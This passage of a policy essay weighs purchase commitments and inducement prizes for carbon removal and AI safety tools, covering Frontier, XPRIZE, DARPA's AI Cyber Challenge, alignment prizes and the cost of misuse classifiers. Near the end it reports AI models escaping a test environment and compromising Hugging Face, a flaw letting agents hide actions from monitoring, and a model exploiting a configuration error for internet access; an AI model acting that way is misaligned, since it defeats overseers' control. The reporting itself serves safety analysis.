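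New efforts to buy carbon removal are still far too small to replace Microsoft. One of the more promising is a buyers' club that the European Commission supports. According to The Brussels Times' *€120m pledged for carbon removal in EU-backed private sector push*, 24 companies have signed or planned agreements to buy more than 390,000 tons for over €120 million. That is about 1% of Microsoft's tonnage. American University's *Observations from CDR in 2025* (2026) asks why other large companies are not doing more. The obvious reason is that carbon removal brings them little direct benefit, which is the problem Frontier set out to solve.

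Microsoft was a large customer, but its retreat shows that suppliers could rely only on the contracts it had already signed. Frontier's unspent money is somewhat safer because its members have announced a sum and a date, though a buyer is legally bound to spend it only once a supplier has a contract.

### Failures and disputed measurements

Frontier expects some of its suppliers to fail. Bebbington told Latitude Media in 2025 that there would be "some real failure stories" and that the aim in this decade was to learn which methods work. When an offtake fails, the buyers lose little beyond the time they spent waiting and the chance to back someone else. But a failure can also hurt other companies. American University's review raises the concern that the 2024 closure of Running Tide, an ocean carbon removal company, put investors off the whole marine field.

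Measurement is a harder problem to solve. A direct air capture plant can meter the gas it pumps underground, but a company that spreads crushed rock on farmland has to use soil samples and computer models to estimate how much carbon it has removed, because the carbon ends up dissolved in water that drains through the soil and eventually reaches the sea. Planetary has a similar problem in the ocean and reduces it by dissolving its minerals before releasing them, so it at least knows how much has dissolved. Rink reports that doubts about measurement have held back both kinds of method.

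When Frontier started in 2022, no independent registry or protocol existed for permanent carbon removal. Frontier could still sign contracts because it did not need to settle every detail of how removal would be verified in advance. The contract requires the supplier and buyers to agree on a measurement protocol and an independent issuer of credits as a condition of delivery, and the buyers can withdraw if that condition is not met. Where uncertainty remains, Frontier expects the supplier to reduce the number of tons it offers. Frontier does not require independently issued credits for small prepurchases, according to its *Approved issuers and protocols for offtake*.

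The science may also change after the parties sign the contract. If the issuer proposes a better protocol, the buyers can approve it, but the price per ton stays the same. A supplier that receives credit for fewer tons under the new protocol earns less for the same work. Frontier needs this flexibility to avoid paying for removal that never happened, but it leaves suppliers and their lenders with a risk they cannot control.

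A buyer of AI safety tools could likewise agree on who will judge a tool before agreeing on the exact test. It would then have to persuade developers to spend their own money without knowing precisely what they had to achieve.

### Who pays when the contracts end

Frontier's members will eventually stop buying, and the plants will need other customers. In the vaccine scheme, Gavi's ordinary budget paid for most of each dose from the start, but carbon removal has no equivalent source of funding. Frontier estimates that removing a billion tons or more a year would cost hundreds of billions of dollars annually, far more than companies are likely to pay voluntarily.

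Frontier replies that governments will have to take over, and that corporate buyers can keep suppliers going until they do. It argues that laws take years to pass and that governments are better served by technologies others have already tested. It also points out that the world spends $1.22 trillion on waste management and $540 billion on agricultural subsidies, so the eventual bill would not be unprecedented.

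The second round of funding reflects this argument. Frontier plans to sign about 10 to 15 large contracts lasting eight to ten years, and it will favour places that have passed carbon removal laws or probably will. Each supplier must explain credibly how public policy will cover its costs by the time the contract expires. Frontier calls this a "baton pass", Trellis reports. Frontier counts Denmark, Sweden, Germany, the UK, Japan, Canada and the US among the places that have passed laws to create demand.

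Rink tracks many of the same policies and thinks they are unlikely to replace Microsoft's purchases before 2028. In June 2026 the European Union was still considering whether to let permanent removals into its emissions trading system, which could become an important source of demand.

Frontier's own timetable is slower still. It calls for a few billion dollars a year of long-term demand in the mid-2030s, rising to hundreds of billions by 2050. Meeting the first target might save its suppliers. At $200 a ton, $5 billion a year would pay for 25 million tons, more than ten times the annual capacity the suppliers began building in 2024 and 2025. But most of them now charge well over $200. The contracts in the table run until at least 2027, so no government has yet had to decide whether to take one over.

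## Inducement prizes and their record, including in AI safety

Frontier's suppliers will need new customers when their contracts end. An inducement prize doesn't create this problem, because the funder expects nothing more from the winner after paying out. But a prize also does less to make a technology available, since the winner doesn't have to sell anything.

Besides producing a first demonstration, a prize can bring in people the funder has never heard of, since anyone who meets the goal can claim the money. A contest with a deadline and a winner also attracts publicity that a supply contract rarely does, and that publicity can draw investors and students into a neglected field.

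Like other open instruments, prizes suit problems where nobody can predict who will succeed, but the funder also needs an easy way to check the results. A few observers with stopwatches can determine which driverless car crossed a desert fastest, whereas experts might argue for months about whether a new training method has made an AI system honest.

Entrants also have to finance themselves until the contest ends, which is easier for a university or a large company than for two researchers with no savings.

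### A century of farm machinery

In *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011) studied competitions at the annual shows of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, whereas most arguments about prizes rely on a few famous examples. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and implements, and the society made 1,986 awards. It usually announced the prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the entries under working conditions. Reaping machines had to harvest real crops, and an instrument measured how hard horses had to pull each plough.

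An 1878 estimate put the cost of this testing at £2,000 a year, when the society was offering roughly five to ten awards a year. If a typical cash prize was about £50, the society spent at least four times as much on testing as on prizes (own arithmetic).

In 1877 the judges tested machines for binding cut corn into sheaves, decided that none deserved the gold medal, and kept the competition open. Cyrus McCormick, an American manufacturer, won the medal the following year with an improved machine.

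Brunt and colleagues compared the number of entries in each category as the prizes changed. Doubling the prize money increased entries by about 7%, while each additional medal increased them by about 12%. The cash was only about a third of the price of one winning machine, so it cannot have paid for much development. But a winning manufacturer could advertise the society's approval and sell many more machines.

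More entries do not necessarily mean more invention, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents. Over the whole century, they found no statistically significant effect of prizes on patents. They did find an effect for 1856 to 1872, when the society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. In those years, one more medal raised the number of patents in a category by about 8%, and the number of patents that their owners later paid to renew by about 18%. Doubling the prize money raised the number of patents by less than 1%.

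The rotation years give the best evidence because the society could not choose categories that were already advancing quickly. Prizes looked less effective in the other years, even though that kind of bias should have made them look more effective. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors responded more strongly under the rotation because it gave them longer notice. They also warn that some inventors may have delayed their patents until there was a suitable show. The society announced only 16 gold medals, so the estimates of their effect are particularly uncertain.

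Inventors might also have moved to the prize categories from other useful work. The 2011 working paper concluded that this shift could not explain the increase in patents, but the published version, Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2012), *Inducement prizes and innovation*, concluded that it explained part of the increase. The prizes therefore probably encouraged some invention. The study measured entries and patents rather than prices, so it cannot show whether farm machinery became cheaper.

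### How often somebody wins

Cuéllar, Dean and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives*, list 18 prizes, 15 of them from XPRIZE, the foundation behind the Ansari spaceflight contest. Twelve had found a winner, in a median of three years. One had made a partial award, two had ended without an award and three were still running. Cuéllar and colleagues take this as evidence that prizes have a high success rate, and they propose new prizes of at least $1 million each for 18 beneficial uses of AI.

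Their list of examples is not a fair sample, since they plan to run prizes themselves. They count more than 300 competitions on Kaggle, a data science website, as a single success, and they omit an XPRIZE for meat substitutes that ended in 2024 without a grand prize. An award also shows only that somebody met the goal. Organisers can raise their success rate by setting easier goals, and the winning invention may never find a user.

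### Driverless cars, carbon removal and meat substitutes

The most influential prize on the list is probably the DARPA Grand Challenge. In 2004 the agency offered $1 million for a driverless vehicle that could cross 142 miles of desert, and no entrant got further than about seven miles. DARPA doubled the prize and tried again in 2005. Five vehicles finished a 132-mile course, and Stanford University's won in just under seven hours. The problem suited a prize very well because nobody knew which design would work, crossing the finish line was a clear test of success, and universities and their sponsors could provide staff and vehicles.

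Even so, turning the demonstration into a service the public could use took another 15 years and a great deal of Google's money. Sebastian Thrun, who led the Stanford team, and Chris Urmson, from the rival Carnegie Mellon University team, both went on to lead Google's driverless car project, now called Waymo. Waymo opened fully driverless rides to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. The race probably brought that date forward by drawing talented people into the field.

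XPRIZE's carbon removal contest ran from 2021 to 2025 with $100 million from the Musk Foundation, and more than 1,300 teams entered. Finalists had to remove 1,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide in a year and explain how they could eventually remove a billion. The $50 million grand prize went to Mati Carbon, which spreads crushed rock on small farms in India.

Vaulted Deep, one of Frontier's suppliers, won third place and $8 million almost a year after signing its Frontier contract. Its case shows how the two kinds of funding can complement each other. The prize rewarded tons the company had already removed and came with no limits on how to spend it, while the offtake agreement covered future tons.

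Feed the Next Billion, the XPRIZE for meat substitutes, went badly. It offered $15 million, including $10 million for the three best alternatives to chicken breast or fish fillet. Sponsors and organisers changed the rules partway through, according to AgFunderNews' *XPRIZE ‘Feed the next billion’ finalists learn there is no $10m grand prize*. A new clause gave the main sponsor 90 days to claim the first right to any investment or licensing deal. Several companies, including Eat Just and Wild Type, withdrew in early 2023 because start-ups that depend on outside investors could hardly accept that condition.

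Six finalists competed in the final tests in July 2024, and in September they learned there would be no grand prize. They said they had met every pass-or-fail requirement, so under the rules the three highest-scoring teams should have won. A judge replied that nobody had reached the minimum score, and a contestant answered that the public guidelines did not mention a minimum. XPRIZE's *UPDATE ON FTNB* states that the teams "came close". XPRIZE's rules gave the judges complete discretion to declare no winner.

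The English agricultural judges had also withheld prizes, but they let inventors return with a better machine, whereas Feed the Next Billion ended without giving teams another try. One finalist told AgFunderNews that teams had adapted their products to the contest at the expense of what customers wanted. Matching the protein content of meat, for example, could make a product taste worse. Contestants had spent their own money on this, and at least one said it would advise others to stay away from XPRIZE. A disputed decision can therefore make future prizes less effective, because teams will invest less if they doubt the organiser will pay.

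### Why entrants' spending is a poor measure

Supporters of prizes often point to how much entrants spend. Brunt and colleagues note that the 26 teams competing for the $10 million Ansari XPRIZE spent over $100 million in total. This is attractive to a funder, who pays only about a tenth of that, but the cost to society is the full amount spent.

Suppose ten teams each spend $2 million pursuing the same design, and one wins a $5 million prize. Together they have used $20 million of time and materials to produce something one team could have made for $2 million. The other $18 million was worth spending only if the extra teams raised the chance of success, improved the winning design or learned something they could use elsewhere. These benefits are more likely when the teams try different approaches.

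Spending totals can also include money that companies would have raised without a contest. On its page for *Feed The Next Billion*, XPRIZE reports that teams' solutions attracted $1.94 billion of investment, and claims a "133X impact" for each dollar of prize money. By this measure, the contest would rank among the most successful ever held, although it had no grand prize winner. Many of the companies were already developing and selling alternative proteins, and investors had reasons to back them apart from the contest.

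The carbon removal contest has the same problem. Its participants reportedly raised $3.3 billion while it was running, but Microsoft and Frontier were signing their largest contracts during the same years. Measuring what a prize achieved requires knowing what the entrants would have built without it and how many people now use the result.

### Prizes for AI safety research

AI safety contests have been much smaller than these, and most have asked for ideas or tests rather than finished tools. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, offered $5,000 to $50,000 for proposals on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when a false answer would look better to the people checking it. ARC received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, including 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000.

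ARC could reward partial progress because it had published a list of counterexamples, situations in which known methods would fail. A proposal could win by working in every situation on the list, even if ARC then thought of a new one that defeated it. Nobody solved the whole problem. Researchers still work on it, but they generally start from ARC's original report rather than a winning entry.

The Inverse Scaling Prize, which began later that year, had a pool of $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. It received fewer than 100 entries. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000 and no first or second prizes, so they paid out $55,000. Entries were easy to check because the organisers could run each task on models of several sizes. But the results soon became outdated, as Google researchers found that performance on six of the 11 tasks recovered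 in a larger model. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere took up the idea and tested whether models sometimes do worse when they reason for longer.

The AI Alignment Awards offered up to $100,000 for progress on either of two problems: how to prevent a system from learning a goal that causes unintended behavior in new situations, and how to design a system that does not resist being shut down. More than 100 people and teams entered, and in 2023 the judges made several awards well below the maximum. One winner, the philosopher Elliott Thornley, turned his work on shutdown into a series of papers and was still developing it in 2025. Most contest entries are not pursued for that long, though his led to theory and small experiments rather than a product that AI companies use.

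SafeBench, run by the US non-profit Center for AI Safety, awarded $250,000 in 2025 to eight benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests. The first-prize winners, which received $50,000 each, included Cybench, which measures hacking ability, and AgentDojo, which tests whether instructions hidden in a document or web page can hijack an AI agent. AI companies and government institutes have used both. By early 2026 the strongest models could solve nearly all of Cybench's tasks, so it had become less useful for comparing them.

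SafeBench therefore has the best record of practical use among the four contests. But Cybench and AgentDojo came out in 2024, months before the entry deadline, and would probably have been built anyway. The prize may have brought them more users, yet SafeBench is weak evidence that prizes lead people to build safety tools that would not otherwise exist.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA has come closest to using a prize to produce cheap defensive tools. Its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025, asked teams to build systems that find and repair security flaws in open-source software without human help. These systems protect ordinary software rather than making AI models safer, but they resemble tools an AI safety funder might want because they are defensive, cost little to copy and perform a task that others can test.

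Forty-two teams entered. After the semifinal in August 2024, DARPA (2024) announced that the top seven would each receive $2 million. The final offered another $8.5 million to the best three. Each finalist also got $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 in language model credits. The semifinal awards totaled $14 million, more than the final prizes, and helped teams that could not have financed two years of work themselves.

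In the final, the systems ran unattended for about 143 hours on real programs, including the network tool Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the programs, so they knew what could be found. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the scoring. A system earned up to two points for an input that triggered a flaw, and up to six for a repair that removed it and left the program working. Slow answers earned less. Frequent wrong answers reduced a team's total, because in real life somebody would have to spend time checking them.

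DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the seven systems together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and repaired 43. At the semifinal, teams had found 37% and repaired 25%. The systems also found 18 real flaws and produced repairs for 11 of them. According to CyberScoop, all 11 were in programs written in Java rather than C.

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second. Zhang and colleagues found that reliability explained most of the difference in scores. Wireshark's test programs needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably helped stop two leading systems partway through. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system using only standard techniques would have finished in the top three if it had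 kept working throughout.

Several of these researchers work at Georgia Tech, so they had an interest in the result, but their finding does not make the winner look inventive. It also does not count against the contest, since a security tool that crashes is of little use. The systems did improve on existing methods in some ways. The standard automated method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of varied inputs to see which ones make it fail. In Zhang and colleagues' own experiments, six of the systems each found between seven and 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

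DARPA reported an average cost of about $152 per task, and compared it with the hundreds or hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay people who report flaws. According to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the $152 is the $359,000 that teams spent on computing and language models in the final, divided by the number of successful submissions. A submission could be a repair, an input that triggered a flaw, a judgement on somebody else's warning, or a report that linked these together, and several submissions could concern the same flaw.

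Dividing the same $359,000 by the 43 planted flaws that the teams repaired gives about $8,300 each (own arithmetic). That overstates the cost to a single user, who would not run seven competing systems on the same program. Trail of Bits (2025) reports spending $39,600 in the final, compared with Team Atlanta's $103,300, though Team Atlanta scored almost 80% more points. A user's cost per repair is probably between $152 and $8,300, depending on the system and the program.

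Neither figure includes the cost of developing the systems. The semifinal and final prizes totaled $22.5 million, which is $2,250 per task if people complete 10,000 useful tasks with the winning teams' software, or $22.50 per task if they complete a million (own arithmetic). The contest was therefore a cheap way to get defensive tools only if many people use them.

Adoption has been slow. *ATLANTIS* (2025), the winning team's account of its system, explains that the finalists had to release their systems as open-source software. DARPA published four on the day of the results and planned to release the rest within weeks. But in March 2026, *OSS-CRS* (Chin, 2026) reported that all seven remained largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. Although the code was free to read, each system depended on its own team's infrastructure, so outside programmers could not easily run it.

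OSS-CRS is meant to fix this by giving the systems a common platform. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body for securing open-source software, took over the project in April 2026 (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). OpenSSF also hosts FuzzingBrain, the system that finished fourth, and has accepted a third tool. According to a summary on daily.dev, FuzzingBrain has found 62 flaws in 26 projects since the contest. This result is valuable, but it appears to come mainly from the system's own developers rather than from new users.

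DARPA and its partner, a US health research agency, set aside $1.4 million for teams that put their technology into important software, about 6% of what they paid in the semifinal and final. A larger share might have encouraged teams to write instructions, remove dependence on their own servers and help the first users. A funder could also have withheld part of the prize until outsiders had run a system for several months.

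General-purpose AI was improving at the same time. Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding assistant, the inputs that triggered each of the 63 planted flaws and asked it to repair them. It repaired 33 in three runs, for about $120 in model costs. The contest systems had the harder job of finding the flaws first, and experts spent a week checking Claude Code's repairs. Still, Claude Code repaired about half the flaws without having been designed for the contest, so some cheap tools for repairing software would probably have appeared without the prize.

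### A billion-dollar prize for alignment

Some AI safety funders have considered a far larger prize. In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, suggested that funders might offer around $1 billion for a solution to an important alignment problem. The FTX Future Fund, a foundation, was interested in similar ideas, and one goal it considered was working out everything that happens inside a neural network the size of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. The fund collapsed later in 2022 without paying out an AI prize it had already announced.

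A researcher at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, spent about 16 hours studying the proposal that year and was mildly in favour, provided that the organisers carried it out very well. The main hope was that a large prize would attract outstanding mathematicians and computer scientists who had never worked on alignment.

The study took the Millennium Prizes as its model. These offer $1 million for solving each of seven famous mathematical problems, and the researcher guessed that they had attracted 7 million hours of work since 2000. An alignment prize that attracted one fortieth as much work would bring in 175,000 hours, compared with about 3.1 million hours already spent on AI safety. A $1 billion prize would then cost about $5,700 an hour, and a $100 million prize that attracted the same people would cost about $570 an hour.

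These figures assume that the funder pays the whole prize. If the chance of a winner were only 5%, the expected cost of the $1 billion prize would be $50 million, or under $300 an hour (own arithmetic). But the funder would still have to keep $1 billion available, and the entrants would bear the rest of the cost. The estimate of 7 million hours is also unreliable, because it is a guess about one mathematical problem multiplied by seven. The researcher later accepted that the Millennium Prizes were a poor comparison, since they have a prestige among mathematicians that a new alignment prize would lack.

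Judging would be the hardest part. Alignment researchers disagree about what would count as a solution, whereas a mathematician who proves a theorem can expect other mathematicians to eventually accept the proof. An outsider has little reason to spend years on a proposal if winning depends on whether five alignment researchers like it. Rethink Priorities credits this objection to Mark Xu, one of the researchers behind ARC's contest. The study recommends engineering problems, where a method either works or does not. These are easier to judge but may leave out the parts of alignment that matter most.

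A badly chosen question could also do harm by drawing researchers away from better work. If most entrants already worked on alignment, the prize would mainly redirect them towards the question its designers had picked. If most came from elsewhere, some might make AI systems more capable without making them safer. Rethink Priorities suggests first getting alignment researchers to broadly agree on the question, and asking a sceptic to look for faults in it. That would reduce the risk, but the study found no consensus on which questions were most important.

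Competition would also lead to duplicated work. Chin found that each of the AI Cyber Challenge finalists had built the same basic services for itself. A billion-dollar contest could repeat this on a much larger scale, and it would give researchers a strong reason to keep promising results secret. Somebody with half a solution, who might otherwise publish it and let others finish the job, might say nothing for years, and the field would lose the benefit of that work even if nobody ever won.

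Organisers could reduce both problems by dividing the money into smaller prizes for intermediate results and paying each one only when the winner publishes. ARC partly did this in its contest by paying for ideas that fell well short of a solution. Rethink Priorities also leaned towards several smaller problems, and one person it consulted preferred several $10 million contests to a single $100 million one. Different contests could suit mathematicians, philosophers and engineers, and would let the organisers discover a bad question or a confusing rule before committing most of the money.

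## What safety costs an AI developer, and what a lower price would change

A prize or purchase commitment for AI safety tools will help only if cost stops developers from using them and developers would adopt a cheaper version. Leike's division of the safety tax into three parts is too coarse to test these conditions, because a funder can cover some costs much more easily than others. A finer division separates research, extra computation, staff and outside audits, security, delay, and lost usefulness.

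Extra computation and lost usefulness are the easiest drawbacks of a safeguard to measure, because a developer can run the same model with and without it. Anthropic did this for its misuse classifiers, which are AI models that read conversations with its chatbot Claude and block those seeking help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, or about 19 more refusals. *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% extra computation for the following version.

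Training a safeguard takes computation too. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that training a monitor for Google's Gemini model on very long prompts took 22 times as much computation as training it on short ones.

Security costs are harder to estimate. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, and said it had "incurred great cost". Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the break-in probably cost $4 million to $15 million (*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, 2026). That estimate excludes the new defences and the lost time.

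| Part of the safety tax | Measured figure from 2025 or 2026 | Can a subsidy pay for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Not covered here | Yes |
| Extra computation in training | 22 times the usual cost to train one monitor on long prompts | Yes |
| Extra computation in use | 23.7% for Anthropic's first classifiers, about 1% for the next version | Yes |
| Staff and outside audits | Not covered here | Yes, if enough qualified people are available |
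| Security | $4–15 million of computing to investigate one break-in; total not covered here | Partly, because developers must still rebuild their own systems |
| Delay | Two weeks for some of OpenAI's training, longer for the rest; cost in dollars not covered here | No, though a ready-made tool may shorten it |
| Lost usefulness | 0.38 percentage points more refusals with Anthropic's first classifiers | Only by compensating the developer |

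Delay is the hardest safety cost to subsidise. A funder could repay a company for two weeks of lost sales, but a rival might release its own model in those two weeks and keep the customers it wins.

The cost of delay can also be much larger than the other costs. Suppose a new model would earn a company $50 million a week, and a safety tool costs $2 million and delays the release by two weeks. The tool then costs the company $102 million, so a funder who gives it away lowers the safety tax by only about 2%. A tool that delayed the release by three days instead would save the company about $79 million, even at the full $2 million price.

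### How misuse monitors became cheap

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compares the several steps Anthropic took to reduce the cost of its classifiers. In the table, a serious failure means that a tester got detailed answers to more than five of eight prohibited questions.

| System | Computation, first generation = 100 | Production traffic refused | Serious failures per million test queries |
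|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100 | 0.073% | 18.7 |
| One classifier that reads requests and answers together | 150 | 0.038% | 8.9 |
| Small classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 27.8 | 0.036% | 8.8 |
| Probe first, larger classifier for suspicious cases | 3.5 | 0.050% | 5.1 |

The first generation had one classifier for requests and another for answers. A single classifier that read both together worked better but needed 50% more computation. Anthropic then put a classifier about a third of the size in front of it, so that only about 10% of the traffic reached the larger one. Together with newer models and more efficient software, this cut the cost by a factor of 5.4. Updating the larger classifier alone cut the cost threefold, so much of the reduction came from general progress in AI.

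The last step was to replace the small classifier with a probe. A language model computes many intermediate numbers as it writes, and a probe is a simple formula that uses them to estimate whether the conversation is harmful. Because the model has already computed these numbers, the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model would need about 377,000 operations for each word or part of a word, while even a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

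The fall in refusals is less impressive when measured from a different baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% drop, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but when Cunningham and colleagues ran their own version of the first-generation system, it refused only 0.073% of production traffic. The drop from 0.073% to 0.05% is about a third. The evidence that the newest system is harder to break is also fairly weak. Testers found one serious failure in 198,000 attempts. At the first generation's rate, they would have expected between three and four, but would have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance (own arithmetic).

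Google has had similar results. Kramár and colleagues note that checking every conversation with a second, equally capable model could double running costs. Their probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks cost less than one ten-thousandth as much as a language model doing the same job. The probe they chose for further study missed 2% to 42% of harmful requests, depending on the test, while Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of Google's cheaper language models, missed 6% to 21%. The probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary requests, and Flash 0.3%.

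It worked best to let the probe decide the clear cases and Flash decide the rest. This produced a lower overall error than Flash alone at about one fiftieth of the cost, though the margins of error were wide. An earlier paper, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), reports smaller savings from such combinations on a different task, with the same performance for a half to a third of the cost. Google now uses probes in the public version of Gemini.

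This history supports the premise that cost can limit the use of safety measures. Cunningham and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, write that overhead and refusals made the first classifiers less practical to deploy. But the history also weakens the case for pull funding, because Anthropic and Google solved the problem without any. A company that pays for a monitor on every conversation has a strong reason to make it cheaper. The closest thing to pull funding was a bounty that Anthropic paid to people who broke the classifiers, which rewarded testing rather than lower costs. The overhead is now about 1%, so a subsidy for running this kind of monitor could save the developer no more than that.

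### What developers do with the savings

A developer that spends less on safety can spend more on making its system powerful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models this choice as a race between several developers to build an advanced AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that would hurt all of them. Better performance may also make the system harder to keep safe.

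The effect of cheaper computing depends on three elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Let α be the percentage gain in safety from using 1% more computation on safety, and β the percentage gain in performance from using 1% more on performance. Let θ be the percentage loss of safety for each 1% gain in performance. If a developer increases both kinds of computation by 1%, safety changes by about

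α − θβ percent.

Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely if and only if the extra performance reduces safety by more than the extra safety work increases it (θβ > α).

Suppose two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, or odds of 9 to 1, and that α and β are both 0.5. Computing then becomes cheaper, and each developer doubles the amount it uses for each purpose. If θ is 0.5, each developer's odds improve to 10.7 to 1, and the chance that neither causes a disaster rises from 81% to 84%. If θ is 1.5, the odds worsen to 7.6 to 1, and the chance falls to 78% (own arithmetic).

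Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that far less research exists on how safety improves with computation than on how performance does. They also suggest that θ could be low or even negative where customers insist on safety, as with self-driving cars. They got their results by solving the model on a computer for many values, not by mathematical proof.

In this model, computing costs the same whether the developer uses it for safety or performance. A safety tool bought with pull funding would make only safety cheaper, which should work better than making all computing cheaper. If θ is 1 and a disaster would cost each of the same two developers as much as winning would earn, cheaper computing for both purposes would leave safety unchanged. Halving only the price of computing for safety would improve each developer's odds from 9 to 1 to about 10.7 to 1 (own calculation from Jensen and colleagues'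 equations).

That is still less than half the possible gain. If the developers had doubled their safety computation and changed nothing else, their odds would be 12.7 to 1. Instead, they spend about 12% less money on safety and use 25% more computation for performance, because winning is worth more when a disaster is less likely.

Who receives the subsidy also matters. Jensen and colleagues find that a very large subsidy to a single developer can make a disaster as unlikely as the funder wishes, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer is free to be careful. A moderate subsidy can do harm, even if it goes to a developer somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals, because the rivals may cut corners to keep up.

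### When a developer would use the tool

A profit-seeking developer will use a safety tool when the cost it still has to bear is lower than the loss the tool prevents for the company itself:

C − S < (p₀ − p₁) × L

C is the full cost of using the tool, including lost sales, and S is the subsidy. The chance of an incident is p₀ without the tool and p₁ with it, and L is what an incident would cost the company.

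Suppose a safety tool costs an AI company $5 million a year for computing and staff and another $5 million in sales lost when the tool refuses harmless requests. It lowers the yearly chance of a serious incident from 2% to 1%. An incident would cost the company $600 million and everyone else $10 billion. The tool is therefore worth $106 million a year to the world but only $6 million to the company, which won't pay $10 million for it. If a funder covers the computing and staff, the company's cost falls to $5 million, and it adopts the tool.

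If an incident would cost the company only $400 million, the tool is worth $4 million to it. The company would then turn the tool down even if a funder paid for the computing and staff, because it would still lose $5 million in sales. The funder would have to pay the company at least another $1 million a year to use the tool. The malaria subsidy didn't require such a payment because patients wanted the drug.

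*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons why an AI company's own loss may be much smaller than the harm it causes. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so one with $50 billion would have no more financial reason to prevent a $1 trillion disaster than a $50 billion one. Other reasons are the high initial cost of safety research, imitation by rivals and the race for market share. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company and argues for compulsory insurance, but these problems would exist whether or not insurance is the right solution.

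Customers can create pressure for more safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models an AI company that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies whose chatbots answer questions about cancelled bookings. An agency whose chatbot gives bad legal advice loses money and reputation. In the model, competition generally leads these businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise their industry's total profits. The AI company may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the benefit.

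Tsoy's result is theoretical and excludes catastrophic risks. It suggests that a funder has little need to fund tools that prevent everyday embarrassing failures, since the businesses that suffer them already want to buy protection. Pull funding would be more useful for improvements to the underlying model, which help many customers, and for protection against disasters whose victims are not customers.

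### Why a free tool may go unused

A safety tool may slow a developer down even if it is free. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models two teams racing for a large prize. Taking precautions costs a team money and slows it down, but a team that skips them may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

If unsafe teams are 50% faster than safe ones, the teams as a group would be better off playing safe whenever the risk of disaster is above 33%. But competition favours unsafe teams until the risk reaches 78% (own arithmetic from Han and colleagues' formulas). When the prize is large enough, even making the precautions free would not change either threshold.

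Making the precautions quicker doesn't help much either, unless it removes the whole delay. Even if the unsafe team is only 10% faster, competition still favours that team at risks of up to about 70%, because the model gives the faster team all of the prize. Real markets are rarely so extreme, since several AI companies can make money at once. Still, the model shows why a tool that saves time may be worth more to a developer than one that saves money.

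A tool may also fit a developer's systems badly. A probe reads the internal numbers of one particular model, so an outside supplier would need access to that model and would probably have to retrain the probe for each new version. Good results on test data may not hold for other kinds of input. One standard probe that Kramár and colleagues tried missed 10% of harmful requests similar to those in its training data, but 88% of harmful requests in another format. The free systems from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge found few outside users for a similar reason.

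Developers may also doubt that a tool works. In the earlier example, a company that would lose $600 million in an incident expected the tool to save it $6 million a year. If the company thinks there is a one in three chance that the tool works as its maker claims, the expected saving falls to $2 million a year, and the company will not accept $5 million in lost sales.

In a 2026 pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, the AI safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A developer can therefore buy and run monitoring and still be less protected than it thinks. Proof that monitoring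 works would help, but it requires a test that both the developer and the supplier accept.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI's pauses are the best recent evidence of how much delay a leading developer will accept. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company stopped certain frontier training for two weeks. It held back some larger training runs for longer and restarted the main one on August 28, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On August 7, OpenAI had also said it would slow development of Astra, the model it was preparing to release, until it had suitable safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests this may have been the first time a leading AI company committed to slowing its own model for that reason.

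Another pause followed in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models on October 1, so this pause lasted less than a month.

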